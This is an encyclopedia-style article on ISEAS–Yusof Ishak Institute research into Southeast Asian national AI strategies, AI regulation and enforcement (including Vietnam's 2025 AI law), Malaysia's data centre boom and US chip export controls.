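# ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute analyses of national AI strategies in Southeast Asia

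## The institute and its comparison of national AI strategies

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute (ISEAS) is a research institute in Singapore that studies the politics, economies and societies of Southeast Asia. Its researchers, and outside writers it publishes, have examined how the region's governments plan for artificial intelligence (AI) and make rules for it. Much of this work concerns national AI strategies, which are government documents, usually without the force of law, that set aims and measures for developing, using and governing AI. By 2023, six members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had one: Singapore, Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines. Kristina Fong, a researcher at the institute's ASEAN Studies Centre, compared these strategies in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2026.

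### The institute and its publications

Singapore's parliament created ISEAS as a public body in 1968. Under the current version of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute Act (1968), a minister appoints the board's chair, deputy chair and 12 other trustees, and can remove them at any time. The board approves the budget and the research programme. The minister can also give the institute directions and authorise grants to it.

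The state provides most of the institute's funding. Higashikata (2025) reports in *ISEAS-ユソフ・イシャク研究所（シンガポール）*, a profile written for a Japanese journal, that the institute spent S$19.78 million in the 2022 financial year. Its government grant, received through the Ministry of Education, was S$16.14 million, or about four fifths of that spending. On its donation page, ISEAS credits donors and institutional partners for its research and events but does not mention the grant. The institute had 181 researchers that year, of whom fewer than 50 were full-time core staff and most of the rest were visiting fellows. ISEAS Publishing, the in-house press, describes three regional programmes, on economics, on strategy and politics, and on society and culture, alongside the ASEAN Studies Centre and a centre for the study of Asia-Pacific economic cooperation. It also describes six country programmes, which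 cover Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Myanmar, Vietnam and the Philippines, but not Singapore.

ISEAS calls itself autonomous and non-partisan. In 2015, parliament debated a change that gave the minister the power to appoint the board. The opposition member Sylvia Lim argued that the older, more diverse way of choosing trustees had protected the institute's autonomy by balancing the minister's existing influence. The minister already authorised the grants, appointed three of the ten members of the executive committee and made rules for the institute. Lim's objection has some bearing on the AI papers because Fong compares Singapore's government with its neighbours and rates it highly. Readers can at least check the grounds Fong gives, such as Singapore's seats on international expert groups.

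The institute's publications differ in length and depth. *ISEAS Perspective*, where both of Fong's papers appeared, carries what ISEAS describes as peer-reviewed analysis of specific current events for decision-makers in government and business. *Trends in Southeast Asia* is a series of peer-reviewed ISEAS monographs that go deeper and rely on empirical evidence. Fulcrum, a website launched in 2020, publishes short commentaries and some adapted versions of Perspective papers. Its *Submission guidelines* allow outside scholars, practitioners and policy experts to pitch articles of up to 850 words, which ISEAS and affiliated researchers review. At that length, a commentary has room for an argument and a few examples, but seldom for the full evidence. Higashikata counted 333 Fulcrum articles and 113 issues of Perspective in the 2022 financial year.

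According to Fulcrum's disclaimer, opinions on the site do not represent those of ISEAS. In Fong's 2023 paper, the institute goes further, stating that it "accepts no responsibility for facts presented and views expressed" and that responsibility rests exclusively with the author. On those terms, there is no ISEAS position on AI strategy to quote, and judgements about Vietnam's law or Malaysia's data centres are those of the individual author.

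### Fong's 2023 comparison

*ASEAN's New Dilemma* (Fong, 2023) examines how far each of ASEAN's ten members had got with its own AI policies, whether a regional policy was workable, and which states could lead it. Fong wrote it nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, when the European Union was close to passing its AI Act. ASEAN's members had agreed in February 2023 to produce a common AI guide.

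She began with two measures of Indonesia's exposure. The country supplied 4.7% of the world's visits to ChatGPT in May 2023, the fourth-largest share of any country, and services that can be delivered digitally made up 61.8% of its service imports in 2021, the highest proportion in ASEAN. From this she argued that digital services cross borders whatever a country's level of development, so states with weak safeguards face the risks anyway. The argument is sound, but the ChatGPT figure adds little support because Indonesia is also the world's fourth most populous country, so its share of visits is roughly in line with its population.

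Fong counted six of ASEAN's ten members as having an AI strategy, including Thailand, whose document she listed as a draft. The other four, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, had plans for the digital economy, but only Cambodia's mentioned AI, mostly as an industry to develop.

She then read the six strategies for what they shared and found three aims:

- developing AI as a source of economic growth
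- building the skills and other capacities needed to benefit from it
- setting up frameworks for ethics and governance

The fit is loose in places. Vietnam's strategy, as Fong summarised it, had five headings (legal documents, data and computing infrastructure, the AI "ecosystem", applications and international cooperation), none of them skills. Agreement this general is little guide to what a government will do first. Fong found a sharper difference in how the countries approached international cooperation. All six planned to work with foreign partners on training and research, but only Malaysia and Singapore meant to use international bodies for leverage. Malaysia intended to work through an ASEAN science committee and a United Nations commission. Singapore already had places on expert groups at the OECD and the European Commission, which in her view let it influence global standards.

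The second half of the comparison covered the laws on which any AI rules would rest. Fong called them "building blocks" and chose data protection, cybersecurity, copyright and intellectual property, and consumer protection. She reasoned that the main risks of AI, such as privacy breaches, copyright infringement and faked content, fall partly under laws that states already have or are preparing. She named at least one statute in every category for each of the six states with AI strategies. Among the other states, Brunei and Myanmar were still preparing data privacy laws, Cambodia and Myanmar cybersecurity laws, and Brunei and Laos consumer protection laws.

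Fong applied a lenient standard in her comparison. She credited Cambodia with data protection for a single article of its 2019 e-commerce law, and Vietnam for a 2006 law on information technology and a 2010 law on consumer rights. She also wrote that existing statutes everywhere dealt poorly with AI-made misinformation, and that laws against fake news are themselves dangerous when citizens see the enforcement as oppressive. Malaysia passed such a law in 2018 and repealed it about a year later.

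ASEAN has no legislature comparable to the European Parliament, so she expected it to produce a guide to best practice rather than a binding act. She wanted the guide to bridge the gap between the six states and the other four, and to set a timeline for every member to adopt a minimum set of laws. Existing ASEAN frameworks on personal data and cybersecurity could supply the targets, she suggested. She urged states that lagged to speed up their pending bills, and Singapore, due to chair the digital ministers' meeting in 2024, to lead the drafting and steer the text towards international standards. She warned that the result should not be "just symbolic in form".

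### The ASEAN guides and the 2026 update

ASEAN released its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, much in the form Fong had predicted. It gives organisations a framework for designing, deploying and using AI responsibly. In 2025 ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* calls this supplement the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Both guides are soft law, so companies and governments face no legal penalty for ignoring them.

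Fong returned to the subject in Perspective 2026/13, published on 23 February 2026 and adapted for the Fulcrum website as *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* Most of the paper deals with AI laws, the bodies that might enforce them and the influence of China and the United States. Of the four states missing from the original count, only Brunei had made progress by the end of 2025. Its authority for the information and communications industry had issued an AI Governance and Ethics Guide, and the country had gazetted a Personal Data Protection Order. Brunei's officials cited the ASEAN guide as a key source for their own, which is the clearest sign in Fong's account that the regional text influenced a national one.

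Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were still working on AI strategies and relied on their digital economy plans in the meantime. ASEAN had also gained an eleventh member, Timor-Leste, whose digital plan does not mention AI. About 34% of its people used the internet in 2023, compared with 58.5% in Myanmar, the next lowest. Fong thought Timor-Leste would have to strengthen its basic digital development before turning to AI.

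She considered the legal gap more pressing than the missing strategies. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had yet to implement personal data protection laws, and cybersecurity enforcement remained weak. Cambodia's inclusion is a little surprising, because in 2023 she had not counted it among the states without such a law. She mentions no repeal, so she had apparently stopped treating one article in an e-commerce law as enough, and the stricter reading seems better.

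The number of strategies also depends on how a strategy is defined. The Tech for Good Institute also counts six, excluding Brunei because it does not consider a governance guide a national strategy. It reports that Cambodia and Laos are drafting strategies after completing readiness assessments with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It lists Myanmar among the states without a strategy, while Fong describes the country as still developing one. Under the narrower definition, the count went from six of ten states to six of eleven in two and a half years.

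### The six strategy documents

The six have changed a fair amount since Fong counted them. Singapore replaced its strategy within four months of her paper, launching a second one, NAIS 2.0, in December 2023. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) then announced refreshed priorities on 20 May 2026, according to its *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). In the update itself, the Singapore government (2026) kept the 2023 vision and rewrote the priority for each of ten "enablers", including talent, computing power and data. It also described national AI "missions" in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare, which together produced around 40% of the country's GDP in 2025. A National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, formed in February 2026, directs this work.

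Indonesia has kept its long-term strategy for 2020–2045 and is adding a shorter plan to carry it out. The entry for OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) gives the roadmap's period as 2025–2029. By June 2026 the government had drafted a presidential regulation covering 2026–2029. Widianto (2026), in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*, quoted its aim as "economic growth through development, facilitation and use of AI". The president's priority programmes come first, including a $15 billion free-meals scheme. Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) reported that officials believe the strategy could raise GDP by 12% by 2030, but judged Indonesia's progress slow compared with Singapore's and Malaysia's. Fong had expected the president to sign the AI framework in early 2026. At the end of July the draft had passed ministerial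 review but still needed the president's approval, a deputy minister said in MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026).

The entries below for the other four states are the documents Fong listed in August 2023. Governments may have revised or replaced them since, and Malaysia's roadmap ran only to 2025.

| State | Strategy document | Year or period | Lead body | Main stated aims | Source |
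|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0, with refreshed priorities | 2023, updated 2026 | National AI Council | Harness AI for the public good, for Singapore and the world | Singapore government |
| Indonesia | Stranas KA, with a draft roadmap to carry it out | 2020–2045; draft regulation 2026–2029 | Ministry of Communication and Digital (roadmap) | An innovation-based country; economic growth through AI | Fong; OECD; Widianto |
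| Vietnam | National strategy for AI research, development and application | 2021–2030 | Science and technology ministry | Legal framework, data and computing, wider application of AI | Fong, as of 2023 |
| Thailand | National AI Strategy and Action Plan (listed as a draft) | 2022–2027 | Digital economy ministry with several science and digital agencies | Legal and ethical readiness, infrastructure, skills, innovation, use in both sectors | Fong, as of 2023 |
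| Malaysia | National AI Roadmap (AI-RMAP) | 2021–2025 | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation | Governance, research, infrastructure, talent and a national innovation ecosystem | Fong, as of 2023 |
| Philippines | National AI Strategy Roadmap | 2021–2028 | Department of Trade and Industry | Infrastructure and data access, research, workforce, regulation | Fong, as of 2023 |

### What the count leaves out

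A tally of strategies shows which governments have written down their intentions for AI and put an office in charge of them, but it is a poor guide to capacity. According to Fong's figures, for example, Brunei had no strategy in 2023, but 98.1% of its people used the internet, the highest share in ASEAN. It also had about 15,600 secure internet servers per million people, more than any of the six states with strategies except Singapore. The Philippines, which had a strategy, had 111 per million. Fong suggested that the four states without strategies might take up AI only after strengthening more basic digital capabilities. This seems right for Laos or Myanmar but does not explain Brunei.

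She also did not compare the plans' budgets or staff. Her table of strategies recorded only each plan's name, period, responsible body and initiatives, not which targets had been met. It therefore does not distinguish funded programmes from unfunded proposals.

Results are harder still to compare, even where a government publishes them. The Singapore government reports that more than 70 leading companies have set up AI centres in the country, that over 73,000 public officers use its in-house assistant each month, and that one agency's drafting tool halved the time needed to prepare tender conditions for land sales. Only the last of these is a change in how work gets done, and all are the government's own figures. Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee argued in a 2026 Straits Times commentary, *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?*, that pilot projects are evidence of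 effort but don't show whether AI is creating economic value. Singapore has the most detailed published record of the six countries, so if their criticism is fair, a count of documents can hardly show whether AI is creating value in the other five.

Counting laws has the same weakness. Indonesia was counted under data protection because it passed an act in 2022. But in July 2026, according to RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026), the government was still drafting the regulation for setting up an authority to enforce the act.

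## How the six states make AI rules and who can enforce them

Most governments in Southeast Asia regulate AI through a combination of voluntary guidance on designing and using AI systems and binding laws on personal data, cybersecurity and similar matters. Fong described this pattern in her 2026 paper and gave Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore as examples of states with voluntary AI frameworks. A company that ignores such a framework faces no penalty, but if its chatbot leaks customer records, it has probably broken a data protection law.

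Some harms are not covered by any layer of rules. A bank can handle a loan applicant's data lawfully but still reject the applicant for no good reason because it used a poor model. Data protection law may offer that person little help.

Fong found that governments in the region adapt the EU's risk-based approach more than any other foreign model. That approach sorts AI systems by potential harm and puts stricter duties on the riskier ones. She also saw some influence from South Korea and Japan, which in her account give more weight to developing the technology. National documents draw on the same international principles, including those of the OECD and UNESCO, so they resemble one another on ethics. Each state is responsible for enforcement. *Beyond the Matrix*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the ASEAN guides do not override national legislation.

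### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam was the first state in the region to bring a comprehensive AI law into force. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Fong listed three differences from the EU's AI Act: Vietnam has fewer risk categories, keeps prohibited systems outside them, and classifies systems by their impact, while the EU classifies them by their use.

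She is right about the number of categories and the place of the prohibitions, but these are nearly the same difference. Lawyers usually divide the EU's Act into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Without the unacceptable level, which covers prohibited uses, it would have three, like the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the Vietnamese law, high-risk systems can cause significant damage to life, health, rights or the national interest, medium-risk systems can mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, and everything else is low-risk.

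Vietnam's prohibitions are in a separate article and apply to every system. They ban conduct, such as systematically deceiving people with fakes, exploiting children or the elderly, and spreading fake content that could seriously endanger national security. Two lawyers at a firm allied with Baker McKenzie noted that the list lacks the EU's detailed categories, such as untargeted facial scraping, and that its breadth gives local authorities extensive enforcement powers. That breadth carries a political risk. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, by the journalist Lam Le (2026), describes a case from before the law took effect. In December 2025, Vietnam sentenced a Berlin-based journalist in absentia to 17 years in prison for content against the government, and the indictment cited deepfakes of party and government leaders.

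Fong's contrast between impact and use has held up less well, because four months after the paper Vietnam was classifying by use much as the EU does. The law defines high risk by potential damage, but its criteria also include the sector of use and the number of people affected. In March 2026 the draft list of high-risk systems still had four broad groups, such as systems affecting human rights or public safety, VietnamPlus reported. The final list, Decision 33, names 46 specific systems in six sectors. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) counted 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation. Only systems on this list are subject to the heavier duties, according to *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Tilleke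 & Gibbins.

Fong also wrote that the law would take effect in phases over four years, but its text has no such schedule. Systems already running on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, so the last deadline is 1 September 2027. The main implementing decree took effect on 1 May 2026, as Nam Dương noted in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, and Decision 33 followed on 15 August. Tilleke & Gibbins add that the decision extended the grace periods. Listed systems launched in the six months after the decision took effect have until 1 March 2027, and the 1 September 2027 deadline covers healthcare, education and finance systems that were running before 15 August 2026.

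The law promotes AI as well as restricting it. It creates a national fund for AI companies, infrastructure and training, and offers small firms vouchers for computing power and data. A company can also test a product in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision, and authorities may then reduce or waive the company's legal duties. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which leads on regulation, also has a duty to grow the industry and is due to set up the fund and build AI clusters in 2026 and 2027.

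### Sector regulators in Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand began drafting an AI law in 2023, then made little progress for two years. Its Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) later explained that the draft was modelled on the EU's AI Act and needed adapting to local circumstances. Under the version Fong described, sector regulators would decide which uses of AI are high-risk in their own fields. Indonesia proposes the same role for sector regulators in a softer framework, which covers sectors such as finance, education and healthcare.

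The argument for letting sector regulators set AI rules is that a health or banking regulator knows its field and is less likely to misjudge a tool's risks. If officials rate a harmless tool as high-risk, companies pay for compliance that protects nobody. But regulators vary in strength, and some products are used in several sectors. A hiring tool sold to banks, hospitals and factories could face three different standards or no standard at all.

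Sector regulators can set specific limits on AI. Vietnam's central bank, for example, has drafted a circular that would treat automated payments for individual customers as high-risk at 10 million dong (about US$380) or more, and would bar AI from making the decision at 100 million dong or more, according to Vietstock's *Central bank enhances oversight of AI in banking operations* (2026). A ministry responsible for all AI would be less likely to set such limits well.

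### Data protection authorities as enforcers

Fong preferred the data protection authority, the public body that enforces a country's personal data law, as the central enforcer, at least where it has the capacity. The European Data Protection Board had already encouraged EU governments to have their national data protection authorities police AI products on the market. Privacy officials from the G7 countries agreed, because these authorities write guidelines, assess how technologies affect people and act on breaches. Fong added two Asian examples. South Korea's authority issued generative AI guidelines in August 2025. Singapore's helped produce the country's Model AI Governance Framework, a later version covering generative AI, and AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems.

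Fong's Asian examples show that data protection authorities can write guidance, but none shows an authority inspecting a model or punishing a company for misusing it, which is most of an enforcer's job. Fong recognised that authorities used to checking how companies handle data would have to learn to monitor the entire AI supply chain and coordinate closely with competition and consumer regulators. Many would also need more staff and money. She thought Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were best placed to do this because their AI industries are more established and their regulators already have ways of working together.

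Thailand looks the least certain of the three. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that in July 2026 Thailand's data protection office was still consulting on basic manuals, including one on how organisations should record their use of personal data. A bill before parliament was meant to fix gaps in the data protection act, which does not define "government agency". Indonesia cannot adopt the model yet, because in July it was still drafting the regulation to create its authority. Vietnam, the only one of the six with a general AI law to enforce, gave a ministry the lead role.

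### The Philippines

The Philippines had neither an AI law nor an executive policy to enforce when Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, wrote *Philippine AI Governance* (2025). In this Fulcrum commentary, written just before the May 2025 midterm elections, he counted at least six AI bills in the House of Representatives, all still in committee, including one that would have created a right to opt out of AI systems. Meanwhile, the elections commission had banned the production of deepfakes for disinformation, and the information technology department was preparing a similar directive. Enriquez feared that separate action by agencies would lead to overlapping mandates. He also wrote that agencies had too few technical staff to carry out new laws, so harmful practices could continue unpunished.

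Some of his evidence is now out of date. He pointed to two priority bills, on cheaper internet access and e-governance, that had taken Congress nearly a full three-year term. Both have since become law, one in August 2025 and the other in September. The AI bills lapsed when the Congress ended in June 2025, and their sponsors had to start again in the next one.

Enriquez also argued that unclear rules could send investors to rival AI hubs, but he named no company that had gone elsewhere. Singapore has no general AI statute, yet its government says dozens of leading companies have set up AI centres there. Enriquez cited Singapore as a state that regulates through agency blueprints, so investors may care more about predictable guidance and capable officials than about a statute. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby, made the opposite complaint about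 Vietnam, warning in a statement that Le quoted that too little time to prepare "could deter market entry". Neither Enriquez nor the CCIA gives investment figures. Both complaints are about uncertainty, which a government can create by legislating too slowly or too fast.

### Checking AI before the rules arrive

Two days before Vietnam's law took effect, the CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium. In *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, a Fulcrum commentary published that October, Aditya Vikram Kashyap (2026) accepted that governments may reasonably grant more time. The EU has deferred deadlines because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. But he argued that a delay suspends only the AI-specific duties. Banks and hospitals still have to obey consumer protection law, data protection law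 and the terms of their licences, so they can start checking their AI systems now.

Under his proposal, the supplier would give the institution an account of what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support those claims. The institution would also run its own tests on local customers, languages and data, because results in English don't show how well a model reads an Indonesian loan file. The contract would require the supplier to give advance notice of updates, report incidents promptly and cooperate with inspections, and would let the institution suspend use. If a supplier refused to disclose its tests, the institution would do more testing itself, limit its use of the model or not use it at all.

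The contract matters because Vietnam's law does not clearly entitle a bank to this evidence. Providers of high-risk systems must give technical documentation to the authorities, but they need only give users a functional description and risk warnings. A small bank is unlikely to get more from a large foreign supplier on its own. It would have a better chance if the regulator required the same records from every bank.

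The industry's complaint about the timetable had some merit. Officials drafted the law in three months, and another lobby, the Business Software Alliance, complained that the consultations left too little time for serious analysis. A company launching a product in March 2026 had to classify it two months before the implementing decree took effect and four months before the government published the high-risk list. But existing finance, healthcare and education systems already had 18 months to comply. For most other systems, a moratorium counted from March 2026 would have added only about six months to the current deadline.

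Kashyap's proposal is also expensive for small institutions, and he does not estimate the cost. To test a loan model properly, a lender needs past loans with known outcomes, staff who can analyse them, and time to repeat the test after each major update. A national bank can spread that cost over millions of customers, but a rural lender may have to give up the model. Vietnam's law subsidises conformity assessments for small firms, but the supplier carries out or pays for them, so the money mostly helps companies that build AI. Shared tests run by a banking association or regulator would be cheaper, though each lender would still have to check that its own borrowers resemble those in the test.

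### One loan model in three countries

Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring model from a company in California, and the model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one province.

In Vietnam, the rules for credit scoring depend on whether the model or a loan officer makes the decision. If the model grants or refuses credit automatically, it is on the high-risk list. The supplier must classify it, notify the science ministry, assess whether it complies with the law and keep a contact point in Vietnam. The bank must supervise it and ensure that a person can intervene. If a loan officer decides with the help of the score, the heavier duties probably do not apply. Tilleke & Gibbins note that many entries on the list cover only systems whose output nobody meaningfully reviews. Approving every score without reading it should not count as meaningful review, but a bank would have an incentive to claim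 that it does.

When a high-risk model causes damage, the bank compensates the customer first, even if everyone followed the rules. It can recover the money from the supplier only if their contract allows it. This provision does not depend on fault, although a consultant whom Le interviewed called Vietnam's liability rules fault-based. Under Decision 33, using AI also does not transfer or remove the responsibility of the competent organisation or official, according to *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) on the government news site Báo Chính phủ.

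The central bank's circular would also cover the loan officer's version. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft circular on AI deployment in banking* (2026) reports that banks would remain fully responsible for AI they buy from others. They would have to explain the main factors behind automated decisions, have a person reassess disputed decisions and report serious incidents within 24 hours. The circular was still a draft in August 2026.

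A bank in Singapore would look first to its supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). In 2024, MAS reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices for the industry. A bank that follows them tests the model before and after launch, asks the supplier to report changes and keeps records for inspectors. MAS cannot fine a bank for departing from the good practices, but in Kashyap's account it can count the departure against the bank's risk profile and examine the bank more closely. The bank therefore answers to MAS for the bad scores. The good practices give the rejected borrowers no right to compensation, so they would have to rely on general law.

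Indonesia's banking regulator, Otoritas Jasa Keuangan (OJK), has issued AI governance guidance for banks. A bank would answer to OJK under its licence, and to customers under existing consumer and data law. But many banks may not be ready to carry out the necessary checks. Disa (2026), in *Risiko Kebocoran Data Jadi Tantangan Utama Adopsi AI di Perbankan*, reported on research by the banking association Perbanas, IBM and the firm K&A. The research found that 82% of bankers saw data privacy as a main risk and that AI governance in banking was still immature.

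In all three countries, the bank is the party the authorities can act against, which supports Kashyap's choice to make the bank responsible. Only Vietnam has a specific rule on who pays, and that rule covers only the automatic version of the model.

### The rules in December 2026

The table gives each state's most recent reported position. The reports for Thailand and the Philippines are older, and drafts may have changed since.

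| State | General AI law | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | None; voluntary frameworks | Good practices for banks, published by MAS in 2024 | Fong; Kashyap |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | High-risk list in force since 15 August 2026; existing systems must comply by March or September 2027 | National Assembly of Vietnam; Tilleke & Gibbins |
| Indonesia | None; two presidential regulations planned | Both awaiting signature in September 2026 | Kashyap |
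| Malaysia | None; voluntary framework | AI Governance Bill due in parliament in early 2027 | Kashyap |
| Thailand | Draft | ETDA revising the draft principles in February 2026, with no date for passage | Fong |
| Philippines | None as of 2025 | Earlier bills lapsed in June 2025 | Enriquez |

Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 5 October that the bill was a cross-sector framework that would complement existing sectoral laws. Indonesia's two regulations cover the AI roadmap and AI ethics. Fong expected them to be signed in early 2026, but the signing has been delayed by at least half a year. At the end of October, a deputy minister was still calling for strict risk controls in finance and healthcare (Antara News, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare*, 2026).

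Vietnam's AI law took effect on time, but its AI rules for banks have been delayed. VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking* gave March as the expected start for the central bank's circular, but officials were still drafting it five months later. The draft gave banks until September 2027 to make existing systems comply, so the delay shortens their time to prepare if that deadline stands.

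## Data centres, AI models and dependence on the United States and China

Southeast Asian governments can regulate the companies that sell and use AI within their borders, but they have less influence over foreign suppliers of chips, computing power and models. Most of those suppliers are American or Chinese. ISEAS authors have studied this dependence through Malaysia's data centres and through attempts to build AI models for the region's languages.

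### Malaysia's data centre boom

*Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom* (James Chai, 2026) examines how Malaysia attracted more than $34 billion of data centre investment without a full data centre policy. The study appeared in *Trends in Southeast Asia*, and the findings here come from its published summary. The investors include nearly every major hyperscaler (a very large cloud service provider) from the United States and China. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from negligible capacity into one of the world's largest emerging clusters of AI infrastructure.

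Chai used process tracing, which explains a single case by reconstructing the order of events and looking for evidence that each step led to the next. For example, to show that a restriction in Singapore sent data centres to Johor, a researcher should find companies that chose Johor because they could not get the sites they wanted in Singapore. Growth in Johor after the restriction would not be enough evidence. The method suits questions about how something happened, but it cannot show how much investment Malaysia would have received without the restriction.

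Chai's account covers 2017 to 2026 and combines outside events with Malaysian responses. One outside event was Singapore's 2019 moratorium on new data centres, imposed when data centres were using 7% of the city's electricity. Operators then turned to Malaysia for its cheap land and abundant energy (Fortune, 2025). Another outside event was the 2022 US ban on selling advanced chips to China, after which Chinese companies began renting computing power in Southeast Asia. By January 2026 Malaysia had over two-thirds of the capacity under construction in the region's five main economies, according to Simanjuntak (2026), in *Malaysia's gamble*.

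Chai found that a series of small, adaptive measures helped Malaysia secure prominent investors. He argues that the lack of an official policy also made the strategy incoherent and exposed the country to risks it had not assessed.

The incoherence is clearest in the planning documents. The 13th Malaysia Plan and the New Industrial Master Plan 2030 promise an "AI Nation", but the operational documents treat data centres merely as foreign-owned assets to attract and set conditions on. Chai concludes that Malaysia has in effect chosen to be a host for data centres, though it has become more selective and more interested in sustainability and in keeping some of the value. Malaysia can sell land and electricity to a data centre whose owner, chips and customers are all foreign, but Malaysian companies may get no more computing power as a result.

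### Counting the Chinese share

Chai argues that a list of the hyperscalers in Malaysia understates the Chinese presence because it leaves out the tenants of colocation facilities, who install their own servers in a building that another company owns and runs. The list alone suggests a balance between American and Chinese companies.

Suppose American hyperscalers run 300 megawatts (MW) of their own capacity in Johor, Chinese hyperscalers run 200 MW, and a Malaysian operator leases another 200 MW to Chinese tenants. Chinese companies then use 400 MW in total, but a count of only the hyperscalers' own sites would put American companies ahead, 300 MW to 200 MW.

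Corporate filings indicate that colocation sites host substantial Chinese workloads, and Chai thinks the Chinese total may rival or exceed the American one. The comparison is uncertain because a filing can identify a big tenant without showing how much computing it does. The balance could also be changing. Lee (2026) reports in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia. This is compatible with Chai's view, which concerns existing workloads rather than new capacity.

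The US was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). These figures are not enough to show how much Malaysia depends on the US or China, because a data centre owned by a Singaporean investor can be full of Chinese servers.

### Power and water

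Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, the investment minister told reporters in November 2026. Running at that level for a year, they would use about 206 terawatt-hours, roughly the country's annual generation in the early 2020s. The figure is therefore a ceiling, and some of the demand may never appear. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, because the expected profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. The utility may end up with idle power stations if it builds for every reservation, or run short if it doesn't.

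Chai describes both power and water as "binding constraints", and Johor had begun to restrict approvals before his study appeared. A state committee set up in 2024 had rejected about 30% of data centre applications by late that year for not showing that they would use water and energy sustainably, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025). The approval rate later rose as applicants became familiar with the process, though it is unclear whether the projects improved or only the applications.

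Malaysia's national utility put the largest data centres in its most expensive tariff band, but critics called the pricing unclear. Talks on water had produced no enforceable rules by August 2025. Jim and Azhar (July 2026) reported in *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* that a complex in southern Johor had drawn the country's first protests against a data centre. In Selangor, the richest state, the burden on communities had become a party-political issue.

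Data centres also add to carbon emissions. Coal and gas supply roughly 70% of electricity in ASEAN's six largest data centre markets, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). Malaysia wants to be an AI Nation by 2030 and to reach net zero emissions by 2050. ISIS Malaysia's *AI and climate considerations* (2026), which Sara Loo of ISEAS co-wrote, examines the trade-offs between those aims. Every gas plant Malaysia builds for data centres now will make net zero harder to reach, unless it closes early.

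### US rules on chips and Chinese customers

In 2026 the US government acted against the two main ways Chinese companies could use restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. A local subsidiary could buy the chips and install them in a colocation building, or a non-Chinese operator could buy them and rent out the computing power over the internet.

The first measure was US Commerce Department guidance, reported at the end of May. It applies the licence requirement for advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its subsidiaries operate, according to The Star's *High-stakes chip war* (2026). The second was a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote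 Access*. Licensing therefore now depends on an operator's customers as well as its owners. Further curbs could follow, because US lawmakers want to add export controls to the annual defence bill, according to Wen (2026) in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*.

Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, written by outside contributor Gerald Mako before the November rule, explains why checking ownership is difficult. Chinese technology companies often use several layers of holding companies, some registered in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and the structures change with mergers and reorganisations. Local regulators often lack up-to-date ownership records. Mako sees their main problem as institutional capacity rather than a lack of political will. He recommends that governments build their own ability to verify owners and end users, and coordinate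 export controls so that outside powers cannot play them off against each other.

In his account, Malaysia acted first, requiring a permit from July 2025 for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips. The permit does little about a chip that stays in Johor but is used by a customer in Shanghai. The November rule addresses that situation.

Thailand looked more exposed. In May 2026 US authorities flagged a Bangkok firm with ties to the national AI programme for allegedly helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to Chinese companies. Mako warned that countries that enable diversion risk secondary sanctions, which could cut off their own access to American technology. In November Washington blacklisted Singapore-based Megaspeed International and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Malaysia's investment authority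 was told to notify data centre operators not to host or serve them.

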